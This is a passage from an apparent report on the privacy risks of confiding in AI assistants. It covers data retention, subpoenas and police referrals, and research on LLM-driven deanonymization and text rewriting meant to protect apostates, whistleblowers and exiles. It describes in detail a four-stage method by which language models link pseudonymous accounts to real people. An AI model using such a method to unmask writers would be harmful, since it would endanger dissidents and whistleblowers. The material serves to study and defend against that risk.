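King and colleagues compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. They read 28 documents, because the main privacy policies often left out practices that the companies described elsewhere. They found that all six companies train on chats by default. This is least certain for Amazon, because its written policies didn't cover the question and the researchers inferred the answer from a notice in its chatbot. Anthropic had asked users to opt in, but it announced a switch to training by default while the study was under way.

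For someone in danger, stored conversations are probably a bigger worry than training. To exploit training, a pursuer would have to coax a model into repeating one stranger's sentence out of a vast training set. A stored conversation is much easier to use because it sits in a database under an account name. How long it stays there depends on the company. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept chats indefinitely. Google kept them for 18 months by default, but kept those a human reviewer had seen for three years, detached from the user's account. Anthropic kept chats for five years if the user allowed training and 30 days if not, so opting out of training is worthwhile for the shorter storage. All six companies appeared to keep at least some data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

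Staff and contractors can read some of what users tell an assistant. Google and OpenAI warn users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. California's privacy law classes religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive information, yet only Microsoft described removing identifying and sensitive details from chats before training on them. Even that has limits, since a message without a name may still identify the user by mentioning a small town, a family business and four brothers.

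This comparison covers written policies, which change often, and it can't establish what the companies actually do. It is still the best public guide to how long a confession typed today may be kept. Thieves may also get hold of a long-lived record by breaking into the company's systems or stealing a password.

### Courts and police

The Washington Post searched public records and local news in 2026 and found a dozen court cases from the previous two years in which somebody cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, police or the opposing side had found the conversation on the user's own device. One man in Missouri had let an officer search his phone without a warrant. The true number is likely higher because much of what investigators and litigants collect never becomes public, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

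In one of the civil cases, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction, and the defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. It included a message asking what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The teenager's lawyer said the messages didn't affect the outcome. But if the accountant loses his job and sues, the hospital's lawyers could ask for his history too, and look for messages in which he doubted his own story.

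Police can also ask the provider for a user's data. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times the total for the same period a year earlier, according to TechSpot. ChatGPT had about 700 million users in August 2025, so the average user's risk is tiny, but that average is a poor guide to the risk for someone a government is already looking for, such as the exile.

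Most requests for user data start from a named suspect. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known US federal warrant to start from prompts instead. Investigators already had the prompts and ordered OpenAI to identify who had typed them. A government could use the same method to find an anonymous author. If a dissident asks an assistant to polish a leaflet and then distributes it, searching chat records for the leaflet's text might be enough to identify them.

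Lawsuits can also affect the privacy of people who have nothing to do with them. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* reports that a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over the logs in a copyright case. OpenAI has to remove identifying details first, and the other side wants the logs as evidence about copying, so the danger to any one user is slight. An earlier order in the litigation mattered more to people who needed to keep something secret. From May to September 2025, OpenAI had to preserve conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted.

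### Whether legal privilege helps

Two US rulings from February 2026 suggest that someone who consults an assistant alone can't count on the kind of protection that messages to a lawyer have. In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive under investigation for fraud had used Claude to write reports on his possible defences, and later gave them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, held that neither attorney–client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. (The work-product doctrine shields material that someone prepares for litigation.)

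Privilege can extend to an outside expert who helps a lawyer advise a client, but the executive's lawyers hadn't asked him to use Claude, according to a briefing by the US National Association of Attorneys General, NAAG (2026). That counted against him, as did the possibility that Anthropic would disclose conversations in a legal dispute.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in an employment discrimination suit used ChatGPT to prepare her filings, and the defendants demanded her chat logs. Michigan Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti held that the work-product doctrine protected her questions and ChatGPT's replies, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) reports.

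The rulings differ in their facts as well as their results, and neither binds other courts. The accountant's position is weaker than Warner's because he has no case yet, and a court might decide that asking whether to report his employer isn't preparation for a lawsuit. Sending the conversation to a lawyer afterwards probably wouldn't protect it, since that didn't work for Heppner. He should hire a lawyer before using an assistant, because he would have a better argument if the lawyer told him to use it, though neither case involved that situation.

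### When the provider contacts the police

A provider can also report a user without being asked. OpenAI uses automated systems to scan conversations, and trained staff review the flagged ones. OpenAI investigates the most serious cases further and notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a victim, a method or a date. Anthropic's wording is broader in that it may disclose limited information to prevent serious harm to property as well as people.

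In a Florida case, the system worked roughly as intended. Over nearly two months in spring 2026, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Leduc (2026) recounts in *Un internaute condamné après avoir été dénoncé au FBI par ChatGPT* that OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. Local police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. They arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two related charges. He received eight years' probation. The woman was herself at risk from a pursuer, and the referral may have saved her life.

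The Brazilian case is harder to judge. A 36-year-old farmer told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son and had offered someone money to do it. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which contacted Brazil, and a cybercrime unit in the justice ministry passed the case to state police on 16 June 2026. The police arrested him three days later, a day before they believed he would act (Diniz, 2026, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*). After 54 days, a court released him because the police were taking too long, and ordered him to wear an ankle tag and stay away from the boy and his mother.

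The court didn't clear him, and in September the investigation was still open and prosecutors hadn't charged him, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a republished BBC report. Police had found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose at his home. His lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so they can't tell whether the assistant steered the conversation. OpenAI declined to tell the BBC why it left out the replies.

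Neither man was an apostate, a dissident or a whistleblower, and under OpenAI's published criteria, losing one's faith or criticising a president wouldn't trigger a report. But the Brazilian case matters to such users because it shows that a US company's alert can reach police in another country within days. Suppose the young woman, after a beating, types that she'd like to poison her brother. A reviewer might reasonably take that as a threat. If her local police receive the messages, they will also learn that she has left the religion, which is a crime in her country. The exile has a similar problem if he discusses an armed uprising in his home country and a reviewer has to decide whether he is analysing it or planning it.

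AI companies are under pressure to report more users to the police. OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not told the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. OpenAI doesn't publish how often it refers users to the police. Without a breakdown by country, nobody outside the company can check whether any referrals have gone to police who punish belief or dissent.

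### The Yahoo precedent

Governments can also demand records, and a company with staff in the country may find it hard to refuse. In April 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a website abroad the instructions his newspaper had received about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Chinese investigators asked Yahoo for information on the account, and the company's records helped tie the message to a phone line at the newspaper's office. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets. Another Yahoo user, Wang Xiaoning, was already serving ten years for pro-democracy essays he circulated online.

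Yahoo argued that it had to obey local law. Its lawyer told the US Congress in 2006 that the company hadn't known what the investigation was about, but it later emerged that the request had mentioned state secrets. Yahoo's chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologised to Shi's mother at a hearing in November 2007, and the company settled with the families a week later.

The investigators already had Shi's email but lacked a link between the account and a person. This matters for AI providers because US law generally stops American companies from giving the text of private messages directly to foreign police, outside certain agreements, but protects account details less strictly. For a dissident whose words are already public, a login record may therefore be more dangerous than a transcript.

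Where a provider does business also matters, because a company with no office, licence or servers in a country can ignore its police with little consequence. National versions of assistants, such as the one OpenAI has discussed for the United Arab Emirates, could change that if a local partner holds the records. A conversation also contains far more information than most emails. Shi sent one document, whereas someone seeking advice from ChatGPT may explain who she is, whom she fears and when she plans to leave.

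### How well the remedies work

The available remedies guard against different readers, and those that keep a conversation from the provider do little about the brothers.

| Remedy | Someone who opens the phone later | The provider, and anyone who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | Leaves no entry in the chat history | Usually holds the text for up to 30 days |
| Deleting a chat | Removes the entry, though a saved memory may remain | Usually erases the text within 30 days |
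| Model on the user's device | Can read any history the app keeps | Receives nothing |
| Confidential computing | Can read any history the app keeps | Should be unable to read the text |
| Anonymising proxy | Can read any history the app keeps | Reads the text without the user's name |

**Temporary chats and deletion** are the most useful for the young woman because they help protect her chats from the reader she fears most. They don't remove the app, the browser history or whatever is on the screen when someone walks in. The Washington Post notes that OpenAI may keep deleted and temporary chats on its servers if it has banned the account or the law requires it, so it could keep an angry message that leads to a ban. The 2025 preservation order showed how suddenly a legal requirement can arise.

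**A model on the user's own device** answers without sending the question anywhere, so no company holds a record. It needs a fairly powerful phone or computer, and a model small enough to fit will usually give worse advice than the leading assistants. The exile could run one on a good laptop. The young woman shares a phone with little storage, and a large, unfamiliar app on it would attract questions she wants to avoid.

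**Confidential computing** runs the model inside a sealed part of the provider's hardware, which the provider's staff shouldn't be able to read. Before sending anything, the phone can check cryptographically which software is running there. The user still has to trust the maker of the chip and the people who inspected the software. According to *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026), Apple, Google and Meta have built AI services this way, but it covers only certain models and providers. With ordinary ChatGPT or Claude, the company has to be able to read a question to answer it.

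A provider that can't read conversations also can't notice a man planning to kill his former girlfriend. If every chat were sealed, some threats like the one in Florida would go unreported, and people at risk from a pursuer would be among those harmed.

**Anonymising proxies** pass a question to the provider without the user's name or internet address. The user has to trust the proxy, and the provider still reads the words. Pham and colleagues tested whether the words alone were enough to identify people who had earlier used an assistant under their own accounts.

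The researchers gathered more than 175,000 real conversations from over 25,000 users. Most came from WildChat, a collection of general ChatGPT-style conversations, and about 4,000 came from software developers working with coding assistants. To simulate every user switching to a proxy on the same day, the researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and the earlier conversations as the provider's records of known users. Software then converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and matched every anonymous conversation to the most similar known one.

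Some of the anonymous users had no earlier history, so any match for them was wrong. Pham and colleagues made the matching strict enough that it wrongly identified at most 10% of these users. Among users with an earlier history, the attack at that setting correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of developers and up to about 10% of general users. Random guessing did so for no more than 5% and 1%, respectively.

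The figure for developers comes from only about 30 people. They may also have been easy to match because they return to the same project day after day, even though the researchers had removed names, file paths and web addresses. The 10% figure for general users, based on roughly 500 to 1,500 people, is the better guide for most of the people considered here, but the exile is more like the developers because he writes about the same country and campaign every week. The young woman might be harder to match if her earlier chats were all about schoolwork, although the experiment didn't test a change of subject.

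Mistaken matches would be common. If 1,000 people used a proxy and 100 of them had an earlier history with the provider, the attack, at the rate for general users, would correctly link about 10 of those 100 and could attach the wrong name to 90 of the other 900. Those results would be of little use to an advertiser, but a secret police force might treat them as a list of people to question, even though most would be the wrong people.

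Pham and colleagues tested three ways of rewriting messages to defend against the attack, but none meaningfully reduced the number of users it identified, partly because a single linked conversation is enough to identify someone. One tool imposed a uniform formal style, another replaced names and removed quirks such as emoji and catchphrases, and the researchers' own defence added text meant to mislead the matching software. The attack could also group anonymous conversations by author considerably better than chance, without knowing who the author was. That weakens the case for the Human Rights Foundation's advice to use separate personas for separate subjects, at least when the threat is the provider itself.

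Pham and colleagues simulated the attack and don't report that any provider carries it out. A proxy still stops a casual look-up by name, but it isn't safe enough for someone whose life is at risk and who has a long signed-in history with the same provider.

### What the assistant should tell her first

The young woman has already typed that she no longer believes, so the first reply should start by dealing with that message. It should warn her that anyone who uses the phone can open the chat, and explain how to delete it and how to check whether the assistant has saved anything to memory. Then it should suggest a temporary chat, or another device if she can use one without being noticed. This should take only a few short sentences, because her brothers may be on their way home.

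The wording of the assistant's reply matters because a user's brother might read it before she deletes it. "Other people who use this phone can see this chat" is safe in almost any household, but a warning that her family may harm her for leaving the religion would confirm to him what her own message suggested.

The assistant should also tell her that she doesn't need to explain herself. To advise her on hiding what she has been reading, it needs to know who handles the phone and whether they know the passcode, but not her religion, name or town. Much of the fear behind the referral view is about what users volunteer, and an assistant can reduce how much they volunteer by asking only for what it needs to answer.

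In her case, the assistant can mention courts and foreign police later. With the accountant, it should raise them in the first reply and advise him or her to stop using any work device or account and to speak to a lawyer before typing more. The exile mainly needs to know that the provider keeps a record linked to his account, and that he shouldn't name people at home who are still in contact with him. If all three got the same standard privacy warning, each would be more likely to miss the advice they need.

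### What only the provider can change

Most of the exposure remains even after a perfect warning, because the assistant doesn't control the app or the records. The app could open a temporary chat when someone asks about hiding from people they live with, and avoid saving religion or plans to leave in its memory unless the user asks it to. It could add a quick exit and decoy page like those Spring ACT built for Sophia. The provider could also tell the assistant which mode the user is in and how long the text will be kept, so its warnings are accurate.

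The records are the larger problem. Storing conversations for less time protects users from courts, governments and thieves, because none of them can get records the company has already deleted. Even a thirty-day limit is long for someone who plans to leave home next week. Providers need some records to investigate abuse, but that doesn't justify keeping every ordinary conversation indefinitely.

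Referrals to police need a separate rule. Before an alert goes abroad, someone at the company should check whether the receiving police punish apostasy or dissent, and whether the messages would expose the user to that. If there is a real threat to a life, the company could send only the threat. That would be difficult, because police want context and defence lawyers are entitled to it. In Brazil, OpenAI's failure to pass on ChatGPT's replies is already a problem for the investigation. The company could at least publish how many referrals it makes and to which countries.

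## How anonymous writers are identified, and what an assistant can do about it

The accountant still has to send his report to somebody, and the hospital may end up reading it even if the provider keeps all his conversations secret. The young woman may write about her doubts on a forum under an invented name, and her brothers could come across her posts. Linking an anonymous text or account to a real person is called deanonymization, and language models have made it much easier.

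### Four routes to a name

Facts that seem harmless individually can identify a person when combined. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite the finding that a zip code, a date of birth and a gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. A clue need not look like a personal detail. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) give the example of a comment about "this left shark thing", which the writer had walked over to see after final exams. The phrase refers to the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, so the writer must have been living there.

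Stylometry, the statistical study of writing habits such as word choice, sentence length and punctuation, can also identify anonymous writers. It helped settle who wrote the Federalist Papers in the 1960s and unmask J.K. Rowling as the author of a pseudonymous crime novel in 2013, as Balakrishnan, Sloan and Aswani (2021) recount in *Protecting Anonymous Speech*. By 2012, researchers could pick the right author out of 100,000 about 20% of the time. Disguising one's style by hand is risky because software can often detect the attempt. Translating a text into other languages and back doesn't work well either.

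Files and printed pages can carry traces the sender never sees. A photograph may record when and where someone took it, a text document may keep the name of the account that created it, and many colour laser printers add tiny dots that encode the machine's serial number. An organisation can also give each recipient a slightly different copy of a document, so that a leaked copy points to one person. Reality Winner went to prison after leaking a secret report to a news website in 2017. A US intelligence agency saw the website's copy and noticed creases suggesting that someone had printed it and carried it out. According to the FBI's affidavit, six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with the website.

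Finally, a text may contain something that only a few people knew. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) gives the example of an invented employee who sees her manager pour a toxin into a sink. Her first draft gives his name, the date, the room and the chemical. Her second leaves out his name and says that it happened "after our group meeting". The word "our" places her among the five people in the group, and if only she stayed behind after the meeting, the phrase identifies her. The second draft may therefore be more dangerous for her than the first. A third draft, which says only that somebody poured a liquid into something in some room, protects her but is no use to an investigator.

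A text's anonymity set is the group of people who, as far as a reader can tell, could have written it. All four routes shrink that set, and a pursuer can combine them. An employer might start with a fact from an anonymous report, check the door and file logs to see who could have known it, and then compare the report with other writing by the few people left.

### What language models have changed

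Pseudonymous accounts used to be fairly safe because unmasking one took a skilled investigator hours of work. Lermen and colleagues set out to measure how much of that work language models can now do. Their method has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads everything an account has posted and summarises what it reveals, such as jobs, places, interests and turns of phrase.
2. **Search.** Software compares the summaries by meaning, as in the proxy experiment, and shortlists the most similar known people.
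3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the people on this shortlist with the account and picks the best match, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The model scores how confident it is in each match, and the attacker discards those below a chosen score.

The last stage involves a trade-off between precision, the share of claimed identifications that are right, and recall, the share of all targets correctly identified. An attacker who keeps only the most certain matches misidentifies fewer people but misses more targets.

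In the main test of all four stages, the researchers searched about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, they found 45.1% of those people. An older method, adapted from one that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%. Searching without the reasoning stage found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from using a model to assess the shortlist.

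Film fans on Reddit were much harder to match. The researchers took 9,781 people who had posted both in the main film community and in smaller ones, and tried to link each person's posts in the two places using only their opinions on films. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the matches it made were correct, the method linked 2.8% of these people, and the older method linked nobody. The result depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90% precision, the method linked 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

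In another test, the researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and matched about a third of the users across the two sets at 99% precision. This test is closest to the young woman's situation if she abandons one forum account and opens another. A new name won't help her much if she keeps writing about the same things.

Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent a description of a person and let it search the web. Of 338 Hacker News users, it identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. They then tested it on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details to keep the scientists anonymous. From the transcripts of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent named 11 people. The researchers judged that nine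 of the names were right, though they couldn't fully verify this. A scientist's description of a project may match only one published paper, much as the accountant's description of a billing fraud may match only one set of records.

Most of the other test profiles were easier to identify than real pseudonymous ones. To check matches, the researchers needed people whose identity was already public, so they chose Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model then removed names, links and other direct identifiers. But these users weren't hiding, and had probably written freely about their careers for years. The Reddit tests have a different bias because they matched two halves of one person's account, which resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one.

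The recall figures are therefore probably too high for a careful writer. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker would decline to guess when the evidence was weak. That is plausible, but they could not test it on people who were really hiding. The models they used are also out of date, so the figures may understate what an attacker could do now.

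### When most targets have no match

In the LinkedIn and film tests, everyone the researchers looked for was in the pool. A real pursuer often can't count on that. For example, if a security service collects 10,000 anonymous accounts critical of the government and compares them with its files on known exiles, many of the accounts will belong to people who aren't in the files.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens to precision:

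precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the files. Of those accounts, the attacker links a share T (the recall) to the right person and a share M to the wrong person. Of the remaining accounts, the attacker links a share F to someone, always wrongly.

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 50%, M is 1% and F is 2%. A system with these rates looks accurate, and it is accurate if every owner is in the files.

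| Accounts whose owner is in the files | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 190 | 72% |
| 100 | 50 | 199 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 200 | 2% |

The system is the same in every row, but in the last row about 40 people are wrongly named for each person correctly named. The security service can't easily tell which row applies to it, because it doesn't know how many of the writers are in its files.

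An attacker can demand more confidence before accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could find about 9% of the matchable accounts with 90% precision. To do that, the attacker would have to wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the accounts with no match. The test included about 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure an error rate that small. So the 9% figure is weak evidence about very rare targets, though it suggests that a patient attacker would do better than the table implies.

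Because the method looks for whoever most resembles the writer, a wrong match will tend to be someone with a similar job, home town and interests. If the exile quotes an anonymous teacher from his home town, the police may arrest a different teacher. A wrongly named believer in the young woman's country could be charged with apostasy and have no way to prove that she didn't write the posts. The real writer may be no safer, since the police can keep looking, and she may have to watch someone else take the blame.

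### How well rewriting hides a writer

Text sanitization means rewriting a text to remove details or style that point to its author. The simplest tools delete names, addresses and numbers, which isn't enough. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found that a commercial Microsoft tool failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts.

Staab and colleagues instead use two language models in a method called adversarial anonymization. One reads a text and guesses the writer's age, sex, location, occupation and other attributes, explaining which clues it used. The other rewrites those clues. The first then guesses again from the new version, and the cycle repeats. Five rounds reduced correct guesses about Reddit users from 86.7% to 41.6%, while Microsoft's tool reduced them only to 66.3%. After three rounds, the guessing model still got the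 country right 46.1% of the time, but the city only 1.3% of the time.

Hiding the city would help the young woman on an international forum. But the test measured guesses about writers' attributes, not their names, and the method doesn't address writing style. It also can't detect a clue that only her family would recognise, such as a joke her grandfather used to tell.

Staufer and colleagues built a tool for whistleblowers that addresses content and style. It marks words by how likely they seem to identify the writer, and the user, who knows what his colleagues know, corrects the marking. The tool then removes the risky words or replaces them with vaguer ones, and a language model rewrites the result in a neutral style. In a test on film reviews by 62 people, the tool cut how often authorship software identified the writer from 98.8% to 31.2%. Random guessing would be right less than 2%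 of the time, so the remaining risk is considerable.

The tool also damaged the texts. In a real whistleblower's testimony, it changed "gray hairs" to "grey body covering". When the researchers ran it on 127 court cases, 43% of the rewritten texts contained article numbers that weren't in the original, 21% contained new dates and 5% new names of people. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a single false date could discredit the accountant's report, and an invented name could put an innocent person under investigation.

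More recent work has focused on style. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a language model describe each writer's habits from five samples and then rewrite the text without those habits. The F1 score for identification, which combines precision and recall, fell from 66 to 26 for ten bloggers and from 77 to 21 for nine online reviewers. An attacker who knew about the method and retrained the identification software on rewritten texts could raise the reviewers' score to 35.

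In their tests, asking the model for a neutral style without showing it any writing samples worked about as well as giving it samples, with scores of 24 and 23. Asking for a paraphrase was worse, at 37 and 29. The accountant therefore doesn't need to upload old emails, and he should ask for neutral prose rather than a paraphrase. The model was also small enough to run on many laptops, so he could do this without sending the draft to a provider. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) is consistent with the comparison, since nearly all the rewriting methods left a similar risk on two of its three collections of texts.

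Asking the assistant to imitate somebody else is a poor alternative. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that this doesn't get past software that checks authorship. If the imitation fooled a human reader, that reader might suspect the person imitated.

Rewriting may also be partly reversible. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) had models judge whether a particular person had written a text. The best model was right 89% of the time on untouched writing. After other models disguised the style, accuracy was between 51% and 76%, depending on the model and the kind of text. But when a model then tried to imitate the original author, it gradually restored some of the style. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may be better at both hiding and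 recovering a style.

Writing style is only part of what identifies an anonymous writer, and the clearest evidence of this comes from academic peer review. Scientists who anonymously review a paper have often submitted one of their own, and Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tried to link each review to its writer's paper. They tested 298 reviews, each with typically about 414 candidate papers. Their system ranked the right paper in its top ten 63.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% by chance. After an AI model rewrote the reviews in neutral academic English, the rate was still 49.7%.

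Wang and Luo measured the clues in bits, where each bit halves the number of possible authors. Rewriting reduced the style information from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but the content information fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. The reviewers' expertise showed in which methods they questioned and which comparisons they asked for, and a faithful rewrite has to keep those.

| Method | What the attacker tried to do | Success before | Success after | Meaning kept (1 = all) |
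|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Guess personal attributes | 86.7% | 45.3% after three rounds, 41.6% after five | 0.67 after three rounds |
| Staufer and colleagues | Pick the writer out of 62 | 98.8% | 31.2% | At most 0.73, at a less protective setting |
| Khan and colleagues, blogs | Pick the writer out of 10 | 66 (F1) | 26 (F1) | 0.70 |
| Khan and colleagues, reviews | Pick the writer out of 9 | 77 (F1) | 21 (F1) | 0.71 |
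| Wang and Luo, heavy rewrite | Put the writer's paper in the top ten | 63.4% | 49.7% | 0.99 |

The meaning scores aren't comparable because Staab and colleagues asked people to rate a set of synthetic comments, while the others used software that measures how similar two texts are. A high score from such software also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a rewritten report could score well and still have the wrong date.

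None of these tests involved real whistleblowers, apostates or dissidents trying to hide from a real pursuer. The number of possible authors also matters, and the accountant is one of only six. In *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014), paid workers rewrote online reviews by hand. With 1,000 possible authors, the identification rate fell from 77.5% to 10%, but with 40 it fell only from 95% to 55%.

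### The accountant's draft

Suppose the accountant asks an assistant to make this passage anonymous: "At our billing meeting on 14 May, the finance director told us not to query the 212 physiotherapy sessions charged to insurers in April. I checked the records, and none of them took place."

Even if the assistant rewrote his text so well that no software could recognise his style, the hospital could still narrow the possible writers to three, because only six people can open the records and only three of those were at the meeting. If the hospital has no other reason to suspect any of them, the chance that it was him is one in three, the same as before the rewrite. In Wang and Luo's terms, mentioning the meeting revealed one bit of information, since it halved the number of possible writers from six to three.

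His risk may be higher than one in three, because the hospital may suspect him more than the other two. Suppose he complained about the billing last winter, so his managers think he is four times as likely to be the source as either of the others. They would then put the probability that he is the source at 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or two-thirds. File logs showing that he opened the April records on a Sunday would raise it further.

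If he leaves out the meeting, he is again one of six possible authors. Changing "212" to "more than 200" helps less than it seems to, because anyone who knows that none of the sessions took place has probably seen the records.

For more than six people to be possible sources, the report has to rest on something more people could know. Patients know whether they had physiotherapy, and therapists know whom they treated. So he could suggest in the report that the insurer ask patients billed for physiotherapy in April whether they attended. A patient, a relative or any of the therapists could have written that, and it gives an investigator somewhere to start. It is weaker evidence than a copy of the records, and the insurer may ignore it. An assistant can help him decide how much weaker to make the report in order to be harder to identify.

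A larger group doesn't always protect its members. Staufer and colleagues point out that an employer could dismiss a whole department of five in retaliation. The accountant might avoid being singled out and still lose his job, along with two or five colleagues who did nothing.

### What the assistant should check in a draft

People who ask for anonymity will often ask for a change of style, because that is what they expect an AI to be good at. The assistant should look at the content first. For a draft like the accountant's, it should go through these questions:

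- How many other people could know each fact, and can the pursuer find out who they are?
- Which words place the writer somewhere? "Our meeting", "we were told" and "since I joined in March" all do.
- Does the intended reader need the detail? The identity of a toxin may decide whether a crime took place, while the shape of the sink it went down almost certainly doesn't.
- Has the writer made the same point before, to a manager, to a friend or under their own name online?
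- Is anything attached, and could the file, photograph or scan be traced to one person?

For most of this, the assistant needs only numbers, so it can ask how many people were at the meeting without asking who they were. It should also ask the user to describe documents in general terms instead of uploading them.

Next, the assistant should rewrite the text in a neutral style, without asking for samples of the accountant's writing. It should then compare every number, date and name with the original and list any changes. The accountant should check the list himself, since he knows what happened. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) notes that hiring strangers to rewrite a text requires extra security precautions. So does sending it to an AI company, which is a reason to do this step on his own computer if he can.

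Removing the hidden data from an attachment won't remove a pattern of printer dots from a scan, or reveal that his copy has a comma that nobody else's has. The assistant usually can't check for an altered copy, because it would need a second copy to compare. It is safer to advise him to send no originals until he has spoken to someone experienced in handling leaked documents. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, describes Psst.org, a service that lets people deposit information without becoming full whistleblowers.

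For the young woman, the main risk is the personal details that build up over months of posting. One post about losing her faith may reveal little, but fifty posts may mention her course, her brothers, a power cut and the week her cousin got married. If she shows the assistant a new post, it should ask what else she has revealed from that account. She may be better off reading the forum and posting rarely. If she opens a new account, she should avoid repeating the same stories there.

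The exile publishes under his own name, so the identities he needs to protect are those of the people he writes about. When he quotes "a nurse at the military hospital who was on duty that night", that description may fit only one person. The assistant should point this out even if he asked only for help with grammar, because the nurse can't check the draft.

### Why it should never promise anonymity

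Anonymity depends on what the pursuer already knows. The assistant doesn't know whether the hospital logs file access, whether a colleague noticed the accountant photocopying, or whether the finance director made that remark only to the accountant. Staab and colleagues note that a text that defeats their guessing model may still reveal its writer to a reader with more background knowledge.

A promise could also become false later, because published text stays available and a pursuer can try again with a better model. When Wang and Luo replaced the model in the final stage of their system with a stronger one, GPT-6 Astra, the system linked 56.4% of the same reviews to the right paper on its first guess, up from 34.6%. Someone whose government might still want to punish them in ten years can take only limited comfort from text that passes today's tests.

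False reassurance can be worse than no help because it can lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. If the accountant believes the rewrite has made him anonymous, he may keep the mention of the meeting, attach the records and send everything tonight. He might instead remove that mention, or see a lawyer before sending anything, if he knew how likely he still was to be identified.

The assistant should therefore tell him what it has changed and what risk remains. It could say, "I've made the style more neutral, but your employer may be able to narrow this down to the three people who were at the meeting and can open the records. If you left out the meeting, it could narrow this down only to six. There may be logs or other evidence I don't know about."

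## How good the safety advice is

Staying anonymous online won't help the young woman much if her family begins to suspect her. She also needs advice on staying safe at home and eventually leaving. Even correct instructions can put her in danger. For example, steps for deleting a tracking app should come with a warning that deleting it could escalate the danger, since her brothers may have installed it.

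Researchers have tested assistants on questions from internet users in general and from victims of stalking and partner abuse. The researchers didn't study apostates, dissidents or whistleblowers separately, so any conclusions about those groups are inferences.

### Everyday security questions

In *HelpBench* (2026), Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues asked 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. They took 50 questions on each of nine topics, such as scams, lost accounts and harassment, from Reddit posts that Thomas and colleagues had collected, and reworded them to protect the posters. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of 40,500 responses.

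For each question, experts listed what a good answer should include and which mistakes it should avoid, and made each item worth one to five points. An answer's score is the share of those points it earns, including points for the mistakes it avoids. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers, and on a sample its scores correlated closely with the experts' own (0.85).

One question came from someone who destroys sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted folder, deleting the password and shredding the folder. They asked whether the shredding was necessary. It isn't, but moving a file into the folder can leave a recoverable copy outside it, which is a more serious flaw in the method. An answer could earn up to 43 points on the list for this question, 25 for including the right things and 18 for avoiding mistakes.

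One answer called the method "thorough" and missed the flaw. It earned 11 points for what it included and 13 for avoiding mistakes, such as suggesting too many steps or using slang. Its total was 24 out of 43, or 56%. Three of the 11 points were for putting the most important information first, even though the answer opened with false reassurance. A blank page would have scored 42% because it contains no mistakes, so the 56% makes the answer seem much better than it was.

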